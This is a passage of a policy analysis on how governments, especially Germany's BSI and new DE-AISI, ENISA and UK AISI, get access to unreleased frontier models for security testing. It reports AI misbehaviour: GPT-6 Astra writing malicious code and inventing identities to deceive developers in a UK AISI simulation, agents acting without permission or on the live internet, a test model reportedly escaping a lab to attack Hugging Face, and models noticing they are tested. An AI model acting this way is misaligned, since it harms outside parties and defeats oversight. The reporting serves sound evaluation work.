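| US tests first | 30 days | 25 days | 5 days |
| US tests first and uses the full period | 30 days | 30 days | None |
| US tests first after a late handover | 20 days | 25 days | None |
| US tests first after an early handover | 53 days | 25 days | 28 days |

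The 28 days in the last row equal the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. If an ally got that long after a 25-day American review, the developer would have to hand over the model almost eight weeks before release. Few companies would want to delay a finished product that long while competitors launch theirs.

According to Axios, US officials asked AI companies in August to submit model versions as close to public release as possible. This makes the American results more relevant to the product customers will use, but leaves less time for anyone who tests afterwards.

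An agency could still learn something in five days, since UK AISI developed its jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in six hours. A team with automated tests ready could run many of them before the release, but it could not repeat the months of work on OpenAI's biological safeguards. If the five days included a weekend, the developer's staff might have only three working days to fix a flaw and let the agency check the fix.

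American testers could make up for some of the lost time by sharing their findings, so that the ally could concentrate on what the Americans had missed. The ally would then depend on the United States for the evidence as well as the model. Parallel testing avoids this problem and leaves the American government its full 30 days, but the government loses the chance to see the model and prepare its defences before anyone else.

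### The October reversal and after

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give UK AISI new models before release. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to The Straits Times. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the change a big win for Britain, which was also preparing to call for international regulation.

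If the report is accurate, companies no longer risk displeasing the White House by cooperating with the institute. They still have no duty to cooperate, and the administration could make the same request again. Its policy on foreign access had already changed repeatedly since June. RUSI notes that the directive showed how easily the government could require what companies had been offering voluntarily.

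The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier model would show whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. Anthropic released that model, Mythos 5.2, in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). As of early December, it is unclear whether UK AISI tested it before the release. The institute's December results on GPT-6.2 Astra show that OpenAI was still giving the institute deep access, but they don't show whether the tests began before the model's launch.

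## Germany and the EU: from briefings to testing

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has been talking to Anthropic about Mythos since April 2026 but had not tested the model by late October. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing a later version, Mythos 5, by 10 September. As a member state, Germany may benefit from ENISA's work, but no public terms entitle it to the results or let German officials use the model themselves.

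### What the BSI learned in April

In April, within four days of Claude Mythos Preview's announcement, BSI president Claudia Plattner acknowledged that the agency knew the model only from personal discussions with its developers.

Even this put the BSI ahead of the other seven European agencies in Politico's survey. Heise online reported that some EU authorities had received partial information. Otherwise, European agencies had to rely on the press or, at best, on colleagues in the United States.

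Plattner said the BSI took Anthropic's announcements very seriously and warned of upheaval in how software flaws are handled. *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* adds that attackers could be expected to have similar capabilities soon.

A briefing was enough to justify that warning, because the advice doesn't depend on exactly how capable the model is. A hospital that installs security updates in two days instead of two weeks is safer whether Mythos has found thousands of serious flaws or a few hundred. The BSI would also have lost more by staying silent about a real danger than by repeating a claim that turned out to be somewhat exaggerated.

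The BSI could not learn from the talks how many of the reported flaws were genuine, how much expert help the model needed, or how it would perform against a network with an alert security team. UK AISI had published its first results by then, which gave the BSI some independent evidence, but they came from a simulated network without defenders. A German agency also has questions that foreign testers have little reason to ask. For example, it may want to know whether the model can find flaws in software written for German tax offices or population registers.

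It is not publicly known whether Anthropic told the BSI about any unrepaired flaws in software used in Germany.

The BSI had little leverage to ask for more and depended on Anthropic's willingness to talk. According to heise online, neither the AI Act nor the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, applied to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had not put the model on the EU market.

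Some academic researchers in Germany went further than a briefing. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and other institutions commissioned tests from Anthropic and OpenAI to investigate the cyber risks of Mythos and ChatGPT-5.5, according to the Max Planck Society's *Claude Mythos, ChatGPT-5.5 and cybersecurity* (2026). Someone who commissions a test can choose the task and look at the result, but if the company runs the test, they have to trust that it used the right version of the model and reported every attempt. It is unclear whether the BSI asked for tests on similar terms.

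### The decision to create an institute

Germany's National Security Council met in secret to review Mythos and consider what would happen if it spread, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in osna.fm's *German Government Warns Over US AI "Mythos" Potential to Skyrocket Cyberattack Risks*. The governing coalition set up the council in 2025 to respond to crises, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs it.

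On 8 June 2026, the council agreed to create the institute now known as DE-AISI. Government spokesman Stefan Kornelius announced the decision that evening, together with a review of the laws that secure essential supplies in a crisis, according to osna.fm's *Germany Establishes AI Security Institute to Analyze Advanced Models*.

Digital minister Karsten Wildberger said the next day that the institute, modelled on the British one, should quickly test new models such as Claude Mythos and advise the government (dpa, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026). He said it should also work more closely with similar bodies abroad and push for common international standards. The plan covered both "security", meaning protection against cyberattacks, and "safety", meaning preventing models from becoming a danger to humanity.

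Wildberger was describing something the BSI had been unable to do for two months. The council's decision gave the new institute, DE-AISI, a reason to ask for models but no power to demand them. DE-AISI is not a regulator, so a developer can refuse its request without breaking any rule.

*Deutsches AI Security Institut auf Weltklasseniveau*, a June 2026 position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, argues that Germany was poorly prepared for the new models, partly because the government did not know in enough detail what they could do and what effects they would have. Bitkom pointed out that Germany had already committed to supporting AI security institutes in the Seoul Declaration of 2024. Pralle and colleagues note that Germany endorsed the accompanying statement of intent in May 2024, more than two years before the council's decision. By June 2026 the British institute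 had been working for two and a half years.

Four days after the decision, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, responded that the world was in an AI race and that it helped to be able to shape new technology. Otherwise, he said in an interview reported by Newswav's *Minister*, "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims". The order also exposed a weakness in the plan for DE-AISI, because even a well-staffed German institute on good terms with Anthropic would have lost its access that day.

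At least one developer openly supported the plan. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobby register dated 5 August, states that the company is lobbying for a German AI safety institute and contributing its experience from abroad. OpenAI had made a similar case for CAISI in the United States. Offering experience is a much smaller commitment than offering access to a model.

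### The launch in Berlin

The institute started without its own staff or premises. The government described it as a virtual institution built around a "nucleus" of existing staff and skills at the BSI and BNetzA. According to Pralle and colleagues, a digital ministry spokesperson said in early August that the nucleus was already at work and was exchanging information with the AI Office and with partner institutes in France and Britain.

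The government announced the formal launch of Germany's AI safety institute in Berlin on 31 August. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) noted that there was no photo call and little fanfare. The digital and interior ministries set up the institute jointly. invest-in.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026), which draws on government information, calls it a "think and do tank".

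In this first phase, the BSI handles cybersecurity and the BNetzA covers safety more broadly. Both are examining leading models, especially their hacking abilities and, increasingly, the risk that people lose control of powerful systems.

The BSI is a natural choice for the first of these subjects because its staff know how attackers work and it was already in contact with Anthropic. BNetzA's work under the AI Act does little to prepare it to test whether a model would evade human control. The agency says it coordinates German supervision and oversees product sectors that no authority previously regulated, while bodies such as the financial regulator BaFin keep responsibility for their own sectors.

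The government was able to open an institute within twelve weeks of the council's decision because it used two existing agencies. However, both agencies have enforcement powers, which may make developers wary of sharing secrets with them.

### What the government has not decided

The scope of the institute's work is the most important open question. According to Pralle and colleagues, the council's decision appears to refer mainly to the cybersecurity challenges that advanced models pose for Germany. Thomas Jarzombek, a parliamentary state secretary, has since spoken of a broader institute. The digital ministry has confirmed a second phase, in which DE-AISI will cover more subjects and have more capacity. No start date appears to be public.

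Under the August announcement, DE-AISI is to assess the opportunities of advanced models as well as their risks, and to pass security-relevant findings to businesses and civil society in an organised way.

Proposals in the German debate go further than the council's decision and would have the institute examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as loss of control, much as UK AISI does. The case for this is that the same general-purpose model can write an exploit and answer questions about a pathogen, so an institute that tests only for hacking may miss a serious danger in a model it already has. But a small team that tries to cover everything may do none of it well. Industry associations want the mandate to exclude labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics, which they say other bodies already handle competently.

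The government also has to decide which models a national security institute should cover. Pralle and colleagues think it should look beyond the general-purpose models that the AI Act treats as having systemic risk. They give the example of genome language models, which learn patterns in genetic sequences and could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. Such a model could fall within the institute's scope even if it writes no software. They also want the institute to cover both open and proprietary models, but they warn that too wide a definition could overextend it.

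These questions affect access because a developer deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model will want to know what the institute may examine and whether its remit could later expand to include regulation. If the government leaves the mandate vague, a cautious company can reasonably wait before sharing its model.

The institute's legal form is also undecided. In a July 2026 reply to parliament, the government said it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term structure.

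Berlin was chosen as the location for the first phase only. Saarland campaigned for Saarbrücken, which has a university, the cybersecurity research centre CISPA, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, two Max Planck institutes and branch offices of both the BSI and BNetzA. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help, possibly including the rent for a time. Bavaria proposed Munich, and individual members of parliament suggested Dresden and Darmstadt. After the August announcement, Saarland's economy minister said the state would try again in the second phase.

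Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin because they expect much of the work to be advising ministries at short notice, sometimes with classified material. That argument is strongest if DE-AISI mainly interprets results for the government. If it mainly runs long technical experiments, being close to researchers matters more, which strengthens the case for Saarbrücken.

### Plattner's demands in October

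On 22 October Plattner told Der Spiegel that the leading AI companies paid far too little attention to the security of their systems and lacked the commitment and seriousness to prevent problems. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*, she was referring to all the large providers, in the United States and in China.

Her immediate concern was AI agents that attack computer systems without being told to. She demanded that companies prevent such attacks more effectively or answer for the consequences. She said that voluntary commitments and promises to be a little more careful were not enough, and that companies could face questions of liability.

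Plattner wanted rules that start from the technology. For any agent, it should be possible to tell what kind of AI it is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. If agents had to present a verifiable identity and a list of permissions to log in to a water company's control system, the system could reject unauthorised agents, and investigators would know whom to hold responsible. This would work best for agents whose operators follow the rules. A criminal running an open-weight model could omit or forge the identity, so the water company would also have to reject any agent whose identity it could not verify.

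Plattner also called for a body to check that companies follow the rules. DE-AISI could not do that without becoming a regulator, which the government has said it is not. Plattner did not expect the problems caused by uncontrolled agents or by people misusing AI to subside soon. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) quotes her warning that "unsettled times" lie ahead.

These reported demands deal with how agents behave once they are in use, and none concerned access to models for the BSI. An authority could partly check that behaviour from records of the agents' activity, without testing an unreleased model. But Germany would get no advance warning from such rules that a new model can do something its predecessors could not.

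The interview is also weak evidence against the argument that agencies soften their criticism to keep a developer's goodwill. The BSI was still in contact with Anthropic when its president accused every major provider of neglecting security. The evidence is weak because an agency that is only talking with a company has less to lose than one that is testing its models.

### Whether Germany has tested a restricted model

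Five days after the interview, Hesse (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, reported on two government replies to questions from parliament. More than six months after the first talks, the government said the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not yet run its own tests of the model.

The reply does not rule out that Anthropic demonstrated the model to BSI staff, or that ENISA or UK AISI shared findings with them. It also covers only Mythos. The BSI can try any publicly released model as an ordinary customer, but it would need the developer's help to get an unreleased version or one with reduced safeguards.

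As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public statement that the BSI or DE-AISI has tested a restricted model from any developer, and no public agreement on terms for such a test. Officials could be testing one in secret, which would not be surprising for an institute that the National Security Council created. Official descriptions of the institute's work do not settle whether it has run such a model, because an agency can examine a leading model by running it or by reading the developer's documents and other institutes' results.

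The BSI can also learn about models from security incidents. It examined an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI test model reportedly left a laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigating an attack can show how an AI agent behaves against real defences, which simulated networks often leave out. But this evidence is available only after something has gone wrong, and it shows what a model did on one occasion, which may be less than it is capable of.

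The BSI expects AI to increase the threat of cyberattacks. In particular, it thinks attackers could exploit newly disclosed flaws faster, leaving operators less time to secure their systems. This is more specific than Plattner's warning in April. The BSI reached this view without testing Mythos, so it has been able to give useful advice without access. But it still can't estimate for itself how much less time operators would have if attackers used a particular model.

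The government does not plan a separate report on the overall risks of generative AI and refers instead to continuous monitoring and existing European rules. Bitkom had complained in June that no sufficiently detailed picture existed. Under proposals for DE-AISI, the institute would write regular assessments for all ministries. For now, members of parliament have to gather the government's view from its answers to individual questions.

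### What the 250 million euros cover

The same replies mention up to 250 million euros, which is the ceiling of a framework contract for "secure and sovereign" AI platform services. Hesse's headline presents the sum as money for secure AI, which could be mistaken for a budget for testing models. A framework contract sets the conditions for later orders, so the government may spend less than the ceiling. The period the contract covers has not been reported.

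Platform services are the software and computing on which an organisation runs its AI applications. The government lists the expansion of DE-AISI as a separate measure and gives no sum for it. Proposals for the institute's funding range from 60 million to at least 75 million euros a year, according to Pralle and colleagues. If the 250 million euros were a testing budget, it would last about four years at the lower figure or a little over three at the higher one.

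A secure platform could still help testers indirectly. If the contract allowed it, the BSI could run open-weight models there without an outside company seeing its questions. The BSI could not buy access to Mythos this way, because Anthropic decides who may use the model and the US government has shown that it can overrule the company.

### How ENISA got access

The European Commission negotiated for the EU. In April it said it was monitoring the security implications of Mythos and was in dialogue with Anthropic. By early June the talks had reportedly led to an offer of access, but the US directive of 12 June ended that offer.

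On 10 September the Commission's spokesman for digital affairs, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He said ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra around the start of that month, so ENISA had it within days of the launch or before it.

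Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which suggests that the Commission obtained the model by agreement rather than by formal demand. The withdrawal of the US directive was probably necessary, since Anthropic could not legally have given ENISA access while the directive was in force. The Commission's new enforcement powers are less likely to have mattered, because Anthropic had reportedly made its offer before the Commission could use them, and it is uncertain how far they apply to a model that only approved partners can use.

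ENISA received access to Mythos 5 late; approved partners had been using it since June. Nine days before Regnier's statement, Anthropic had released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a set of American organisations, so ENISA was then testing the previous version. An older model can still find flaws that need repair, but testing it reveals less about what the newest models can do. It is unclear whether ENISA has since received Mythos 5.1 or its successor, Mythos 5.2.

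The Commission has not published the terms. Outsiders do not know whether ENISA's version has reduced safeguards, how long the access lasts, what Anthropic can see of ENISA's work, or whether ENISA may share its findings with member states. "Testing" could mean that ENISA is measuring what Mythos 5 can do, or that it is trying the model out on software it wants to protect. The earlier plan for ENISA to join Project Glasswing suggests the second, though the two can overlap.

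### What ENISA's access gives Germany

ENISA's job is to help member states defend their networks, so Germany can expect some benefit. If ENISA uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in a widely used email server, the BSI can warn German operators without using the model itself. ENISA's staff can also tell their German colleagues whether Anthropic's claims match what they have seen. That would be an improvement on April, when the BSI could ask only the developer.

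Access for ENISA does not itself give the BSI access. No public statement indicates that German officials will have an account, a place on ENISA's testing team or a say in which tests it runs. The table compares what the BSI could learn by different routes. It assumes that ENISA may share its findings, which has not been confirmed.

| Question for the BSI | Talks with the developer | ENISA's tests | Tests by the BSI |
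|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model find genuine flaws in common software? | Only the developer's account | Yes, if ENISA tests for this | Yes |
| Can it break into a network built like a German ministry's? | No direct evidence | Only if Germany shares the network's design | Yes, on a replica |
| What can it do without its safeguards? | Only the developer's account | Unknown, because ENISA's terms are not public | Only with a reduced-safeguard model |
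| Would a disputed result hold up in a second test? | Only if the developer repeats it | Only if ENISA repeats it | Yes, while access lasts |

The ministry example shows why a country might want its own access even if ENISA shared everything. To have the test run, Germany would have to tell ENISA how it protects a sensitive network. If the model runs on Anthropic's servers, the network's design could also pass through an American company's systems. The BSI might reasonably decide that the result isn't worth the disclosure. If the BSI ran the test itself, it would not have to tell ENISA about the network, but exposure to Anthropic would remain a problem unless the company agreed not to record the BSI's queries or installed the model on a German system.

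EU institutions also look for different dangers than national governments do. Pralle and colleagues note that each member state remains responsible for its own national security, while the AI Office supervises developers for the Union as a whole. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market and by harm that can spread widely, not by a single country's exposure. A model that was unusually good at attacking a program used only by German local authorities could be a serious problem for Germany but a minor one for the EU.

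Germany could instead rely on partner institutes outside the EU system. Joint statements with Britain and France indicate that DE-AISI is to join the international network of such institutes, and until Germany builds its own capacity, it will depend heavily on what they choose to share. But these partners may also lack access to models. In September 2026, UK AISI, the most experienced of them in Europe, had been left out of the tests of Mythos 5.1.

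## What happens to the information after a test

How much Germany can learn from partner institutes depends partly on what those institutes are free to share. A test produces transcripts, scores and often a list of weaknesses. The developer may have supplied its documents in confidence, the government may classify the results, and a precise account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it.

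| Flow | Who mainly controls it | Usual limits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to agency | The developer, unless a law compels disclosure | Trade secrets; fear of leaks about safeguards |
| Agency back to developer | The agency | Classified questions and answers; the need to keep tests private |
| Agency to other departments | The agency and its government | Promises of confidentiality; security clearances |
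| Agency to foreign partners | The agency's government, and the developer where its consent is needed | Classification; trade secrets; national advantage |
| Agency or developer to the public | Whoever holds the finding, though a government can silence its own agency | All of the above, and the danger of helping attackers |

### Between the developer and the agency

Information that a developer withholds before a test limits what the tester can conclude afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, includes an example. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, measured how often the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested. At one setting this happened in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. A comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's immediate predecessor, would have been more useful, but Apollo could not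 make it because it had no access to Sol's reasoning. A government agency would have the same problem if it lacked the records needed for a comparison.

The agency decides what to tell the developer, and secrecy can make its feedback vague. Suppose the agency asks a model 50 classified questions about nuclear weapons and finds three of the answers dangerous. It can tell the developer that there is a problem, but it can't show those answers to engineers without security clearance, so they have to guess what to fix.

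Unclassified tests have a milder version of this problem. If the agency shares every question, the developer may train its next model on them, even by accident, and a good score on the test would then mean little. The agency can instead share a few examples of each weakness and keep the rest of its questions for later tests. To fix a jailbreak, the developer usually needs the exact attack, so the agency has more reason to share everything.

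### When a finding reaches other departments

The developer may have little say over who else in government sees an agency's findings, for example through the TRAINS Taskforce in the United States. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime and writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He doesn't name them, so they may include the Anthropic and OpenAI models already publicly known to have been restricted.

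In Germany, a finding could reach a regulator through the new institute, DE-AISI. Pralle and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in August 2026, worried that the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) could use what a developer tells DE-AISI to ask the European Commission to act under the AI Act. A company that reports an unfixed weakness to DE-AISI could therefore be supplying evidence against itself, and it will share less if it expects this.

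They suggest limiting what DE-AISI passes to the two authorities to "general, non-developer-specific findings". Suppose the institute discovers that an unreleased model can break into the control software of German waterworks. It could tell the BSI that frontier models can now attack this kind of software, and the BSI could warn the waterworks. The institute would not name the model or hand over the developer's documents.

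The worry is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Pralle and colleagues describe what developers may fear, but give no case of a developer refusing access for this reason. BNetzA would need a supervisory reason to approach the Commission, and the Commission can already demand information from the developer directly. Withholding information from DE-AISI might therefore protect a company only until the Commission asked for it. Separation also does not guarantee access, as UK AISI's experience with Mythos 5.1 showed.

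The remedy is also hard to apply because only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a "general" finding published in the week of a major launch would point to one of them. The institute might have to delay publication or combine results from several models. As long as its staff come from the BSI and BNetzA, someone who learns a secret at the institute may also return to an agency job where it is useful. The BSI has described DE-AISI as non-regulatory, which Pralle and colleagues welcome, but that description doesn't settle who may read which files.

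Wählisch is more concerned that nobody will act on a serious finding. He argues that without a formal process for acting on its evaluations, the institute could produce impressive research that changes nothing. He wants Germany to decide which authority can demand a correction, when the BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must get involved, and when the public should hear about a danger.

The two positions conflict in the waterworks example. A general warning is enough for the people defending the waterworks, who need to repair their software whichever model found the flaw, but the AI Office can't restrict a model that nobody has identified. The AI Office may not need to know if the developer agrees to fix the problem before release, but the case is harder when the developer disputes or ignores a severe finding.

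A narrow exception for that case would have to define how severe a finding must be, give the developer a short time to respond, and specify who decides whether to name the model to the AI Office. Routine weaknesses would stay confidential. The exception would still reduce cooperation somewhat, because a company that expects a terrible result has the most reason to avoid the test.

### What institutes share across borders

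Wählisch lists comparable institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, in addition to those in Britain and the United States. Governments including Germany's agreed to support networks between these institutes in a statement of intent at Seoul in 2024.

Methods are the easiest thing for these institutes to exchange, because a set of questions, a simulated network or a scoring program need not contain any developer's secrets. When members of the international network ran their first joint test in late 2024, they used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download, so no institute needed special access. By running the same test, several institutes can also find out whether a difference in scores comes from the model or from the testers.

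Results on unreleased models are harder to share because the institute that ran the test received the model under terms specific to that institute. The British and American institutes shared results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, but a promise of confidentiality to a developer or a government's decision to classify the result can prevent such an exchange. A partner may also receive only a conclusion, such as "the model completed the attack", without the transcripts needed to check it.

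Germany depends heavily on these exchanges while it builds its own capacity. It is unclear whether DE-AISI received any unpublished results through its early contacts with its British and French counterparts.

Germany needs no special relationship to get published results, but to get confidential ones it needs a partner that has tested the model, is allowed to share its findings, and chooses to do so. Even with a borrowed testing method, Germany would still need access to a restricted model to test it. DE-AISI would probably receive more information if it could offer something in return, such as tests of whether safeguards work as well in German as in English.

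### What the public gets to read

UK AISI publishes detailed results on named models. In May 2026, for example, it reported that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* gives the official reasons for publishing the institute's findings, which are to build trust, counter hype, inform policy and guide work with developers.

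CAISI's May 2026 announcement gave the number of evaluations but not their results, so readers can't tell whether any models failed. Since CAISI's public reports stopped in June, people outside government have had to learn largely from developers what American government testers found.

Developers' reports can be brief about outside tests. In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the risk from automated AI research remains low and adds that METR's external testing was consistent with this. Readers can't learn from that sentence how thorough the testing was or how close the result was.

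Sometimes both the developer and the evaluator publish accounts of what happened in a test. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI, some of whose models were involved in incidents during outside tests, emphasised that testers had used reduced safeguards and conditions that differed from ordinary use. According to Wählisch, UK AISI acknowledged that it had not actively monitored the agent in the most serious case. Together, the accounts show that both the test setup and the supervision mattered.

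Some results have to stay secret, but Wählisch suggests that Germany's institute could still publish combined figures, anonymised cases and accounts of policies that changed because of its work. The public could then judge whether the institute was useful, though not whether a particular model was safe.

### What a reader can check about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its system card describes a test in which UK AISI checked whether the model would attack outsiders to complete a task. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. Other AI models simulated the responses, so no real project was harmed.

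Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI published these counts, so readers can check whether the difference could be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the true rate was probably between 9% and 15% without the explicit rule, and between 0.05% and 1.4% with it. These ranges are far apart, so the rule clearly made a difference in this simulation.

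Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear whether the 27% refers to all cases or only to those in which the model asked. The summary also includes no score for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, so readers can't use the test to check OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor.

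The card's opening overview includes that claim among its seven main points, stating that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. It doesn't mention that Astra attacked targets outside its scope in UK AISI's test. Both findings can be true, since a model can improve and still misbehave, but someone who read only the overview would miss the government's most worrying result.

OpenAI includes the testers' reservations. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes noticed inaccuracies in them. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence about real attacks. UK AISI was running further experiments on this. Apollo, which had only three days to test, thought the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

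An outsider can't repeat UK AISI's test exactly, because the institute used an internal version of its testing software, Inspect Petri. A reader of the card also can't confirm that OpenAI's list of "key findings" includes everything the institute considered important. There is reason to be cautious about unchecked numbers. According to the card's change log, on 22 September, nearly three weeks after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because it had originally configured the test wrongly.

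Readers can check claims about Astra's hacking ability against other sources. UK AISI published its own results on the Zero Energy network in December. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% to 59%. Astra also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real software, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges in that test unsolved. Irregular is one of OpenAI's testing partners, so it is not wholly independent. Still, two organisations outside OpenAI found strong hacking skills using different tests, so that conclusion is more reliable than any conclusion about Astra's unsupervised behaviour based on the card alone.

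### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The US government considered the findings too sensitive to publish in full. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so an ordinary software update can't remove them. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

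The information first went from the developers to the government. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress in private conversations that began in the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

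The government then asked the companies to pause. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had reportedly nearly stopped in November. VandeHei said it was unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement does not mention a pause. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

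The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the call, while the NSA and two other government offices said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply.

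The companies consulted the government on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. This gives attackers less information, but it also prevents outsiders from verifying the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly".

Anthropic had been much more open about cryptographic attacks that didn't threaten systems in use. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. On 30 November the company also announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers were able to assess that attack and said it wasn't practical, but no outsider can yet assess the withheld weaknesses.

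The NSA may want lasting control over such findings. According to The Jerusalem Post, it is considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptographic work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these measures would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

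A right to the first look would give the NSA a conflict of interest, because a weakness is most useful to its codebreakers while other countries don't know about it. In December the agency warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, which counts against the suspicion that it would keep weaknesses secret to exploit them. But if the proposal became a binding rule, a developer might need the NSA's agreement before telling an allied institute about a flaw.

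The case also complicates the argument of Pralle and colleagues. The companies shared alarming findings with an agency that then asked them to stop their research, so the prospect of unwelcome consequences did not deter them. But they had an unusually strong reason to share, because the same weaknesses threatened their own systems. A company might be less forthcoming about a defect that only a regulator would want it to fix.

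The joint statement mentions reports only to the US government. It is unclear whether the BSI, UK AISI or any other allied agency learned of the weaknesses before 2 December. The BSI can still use the public warning to urge German organisations to replace older encryption sooner. But the statement doesn't name the affected methods or estimate the cost of an attack, so it gives the BSI little help in deciding which systems a hospital or tax office should replace first.

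## What expertise an agency needs

A minister needs an adviser who can interpret a test result, such as a report that a model completed a 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts. The adviser doesn't need to know how to run the test, and someone who can run it may not be able to build a new one. An agency can therefore acquire expertise in stages, and at each stage it can check something it previously had to take on trust.

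### Six kinds of work

The table runs roughly from the easiest work to the hardest. The clearance column is a rule of thumb, and some agencies are stricter.

| Work | Main skills | Security clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning a briefing | Cybersecurity or biology; experience with evaluations; basic statistics | If the briefing is classified |
| Running an existing test | Software and machine-learning engineering; statistics | Rarely for public tests |
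| Building a new test | Cybersecurity, virology or chemistry; experimental design; software engineering | If the questions or answers are secret |
| Eliciting full ability | Machine-learning engineering, with a subject expert | Same as for the test |
| Judging safeguards | Attacking AI systems; subject knowledge to assess the answers | Often, because a working attack is sensitive |
| Studying a model's internals | Interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model); statistics | Depends on the model and the terms of access |

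An agency that can question a briefing can notice when a good score depends on favourable test conditions. For example, it can ask whether the model learned during the test which of its answers were wrong. UK AISI's researchers tested models with and without this feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that letting models resubmit answers raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points with the feedback and only 9.3 points without it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works, but less so for someone following a model's advice on growing a virus.

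Running an existing test requires engineers, even though many tests are public and UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect. The engineers have to keep hundreds of long runs going and notice when a score is wrong. UK AISI's researchers used 86 of the 89 tasks in one public set, TerminalBench, because the scoring program did not reliably return a result for the other three. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, points out that evaluators must also read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to learn whether it found an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Staff must also watch the agent while it works, which UK AISI did not do in the most serious incident of July 2026.

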